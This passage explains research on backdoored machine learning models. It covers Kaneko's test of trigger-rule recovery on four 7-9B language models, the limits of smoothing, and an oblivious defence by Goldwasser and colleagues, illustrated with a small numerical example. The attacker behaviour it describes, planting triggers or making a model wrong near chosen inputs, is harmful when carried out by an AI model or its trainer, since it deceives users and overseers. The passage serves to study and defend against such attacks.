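Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two trigger rules that each depended on a secret key. When the key was easy to learn, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. Both stayed at chance when recovering the rule amounted to solving a hard cryptographic problem.

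The result assumes the defender has representative examples of inputs that do and don't activate the backdoor, which may be hard to collect. It does not cover attackers who tamper with the weights or the random numbers, as in the 2022 constructions, or who optimise the poisoned inputs against a secret.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to neutralise a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. The 2022 paper proposed smoothing, which averages the model's scores over many copies of the input, each with different random noise added. This protects against changes much smaller than the noise. But more noise makes the model less accurate, and an attacker who knows the noise level can plan a larger change.

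Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a malicious trainer can make the model wrong on every input close to a chosen one, so averaging its outputs over those inputs also gives a wrong answer. Such inputs are so rare that overall accuracy hardly changes. They instead propose working out the answer from the model's outputs on inputs elsewhere.

Suppose the correct score for an input is 2x1 − 2x2, which is 2 at the point (3, 2). A tampered model returns −10 everywhere near that point but is correct elsewhere. Smoothing, which averages nearby scores, gives about −10. The defender can instead query (1, 4) and (5, 0), which lie on opposite sides of (3, 2) at equal distances. Their scores are −6 and 10, which average to the correct score of 2.

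The actual method repeats this with many random sets of points, chosen so that each query looks like an ordinary input. To corrupt most of the answers, the attacker would have to make the model wrong on many ordinary inputs, which would show up as low accuracy. The defender only needs to query the model and makes no assumptions about how the attacker built it.

The method requires the true labels to have a suitable structure. Goldwasser and colleagues can correct the answer for one input at a time if the labels are close to a linear or polynomial function. They can produce an entire clean model if the labels are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few of the inputs. The cleaned answers are guaranteed to be accurate on average and essentially the same whether or not the original model had a backdoor, although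 individual answers can still be wrong.

Goldwasser and colleagues also show that no such method can work for every distribution of data, so some assumption of this kind is necessary. The guarantee does not extend to ordinary image classifiers, because nobody has shown that the classes people assign to photographs are close to a simple function of the pixels.
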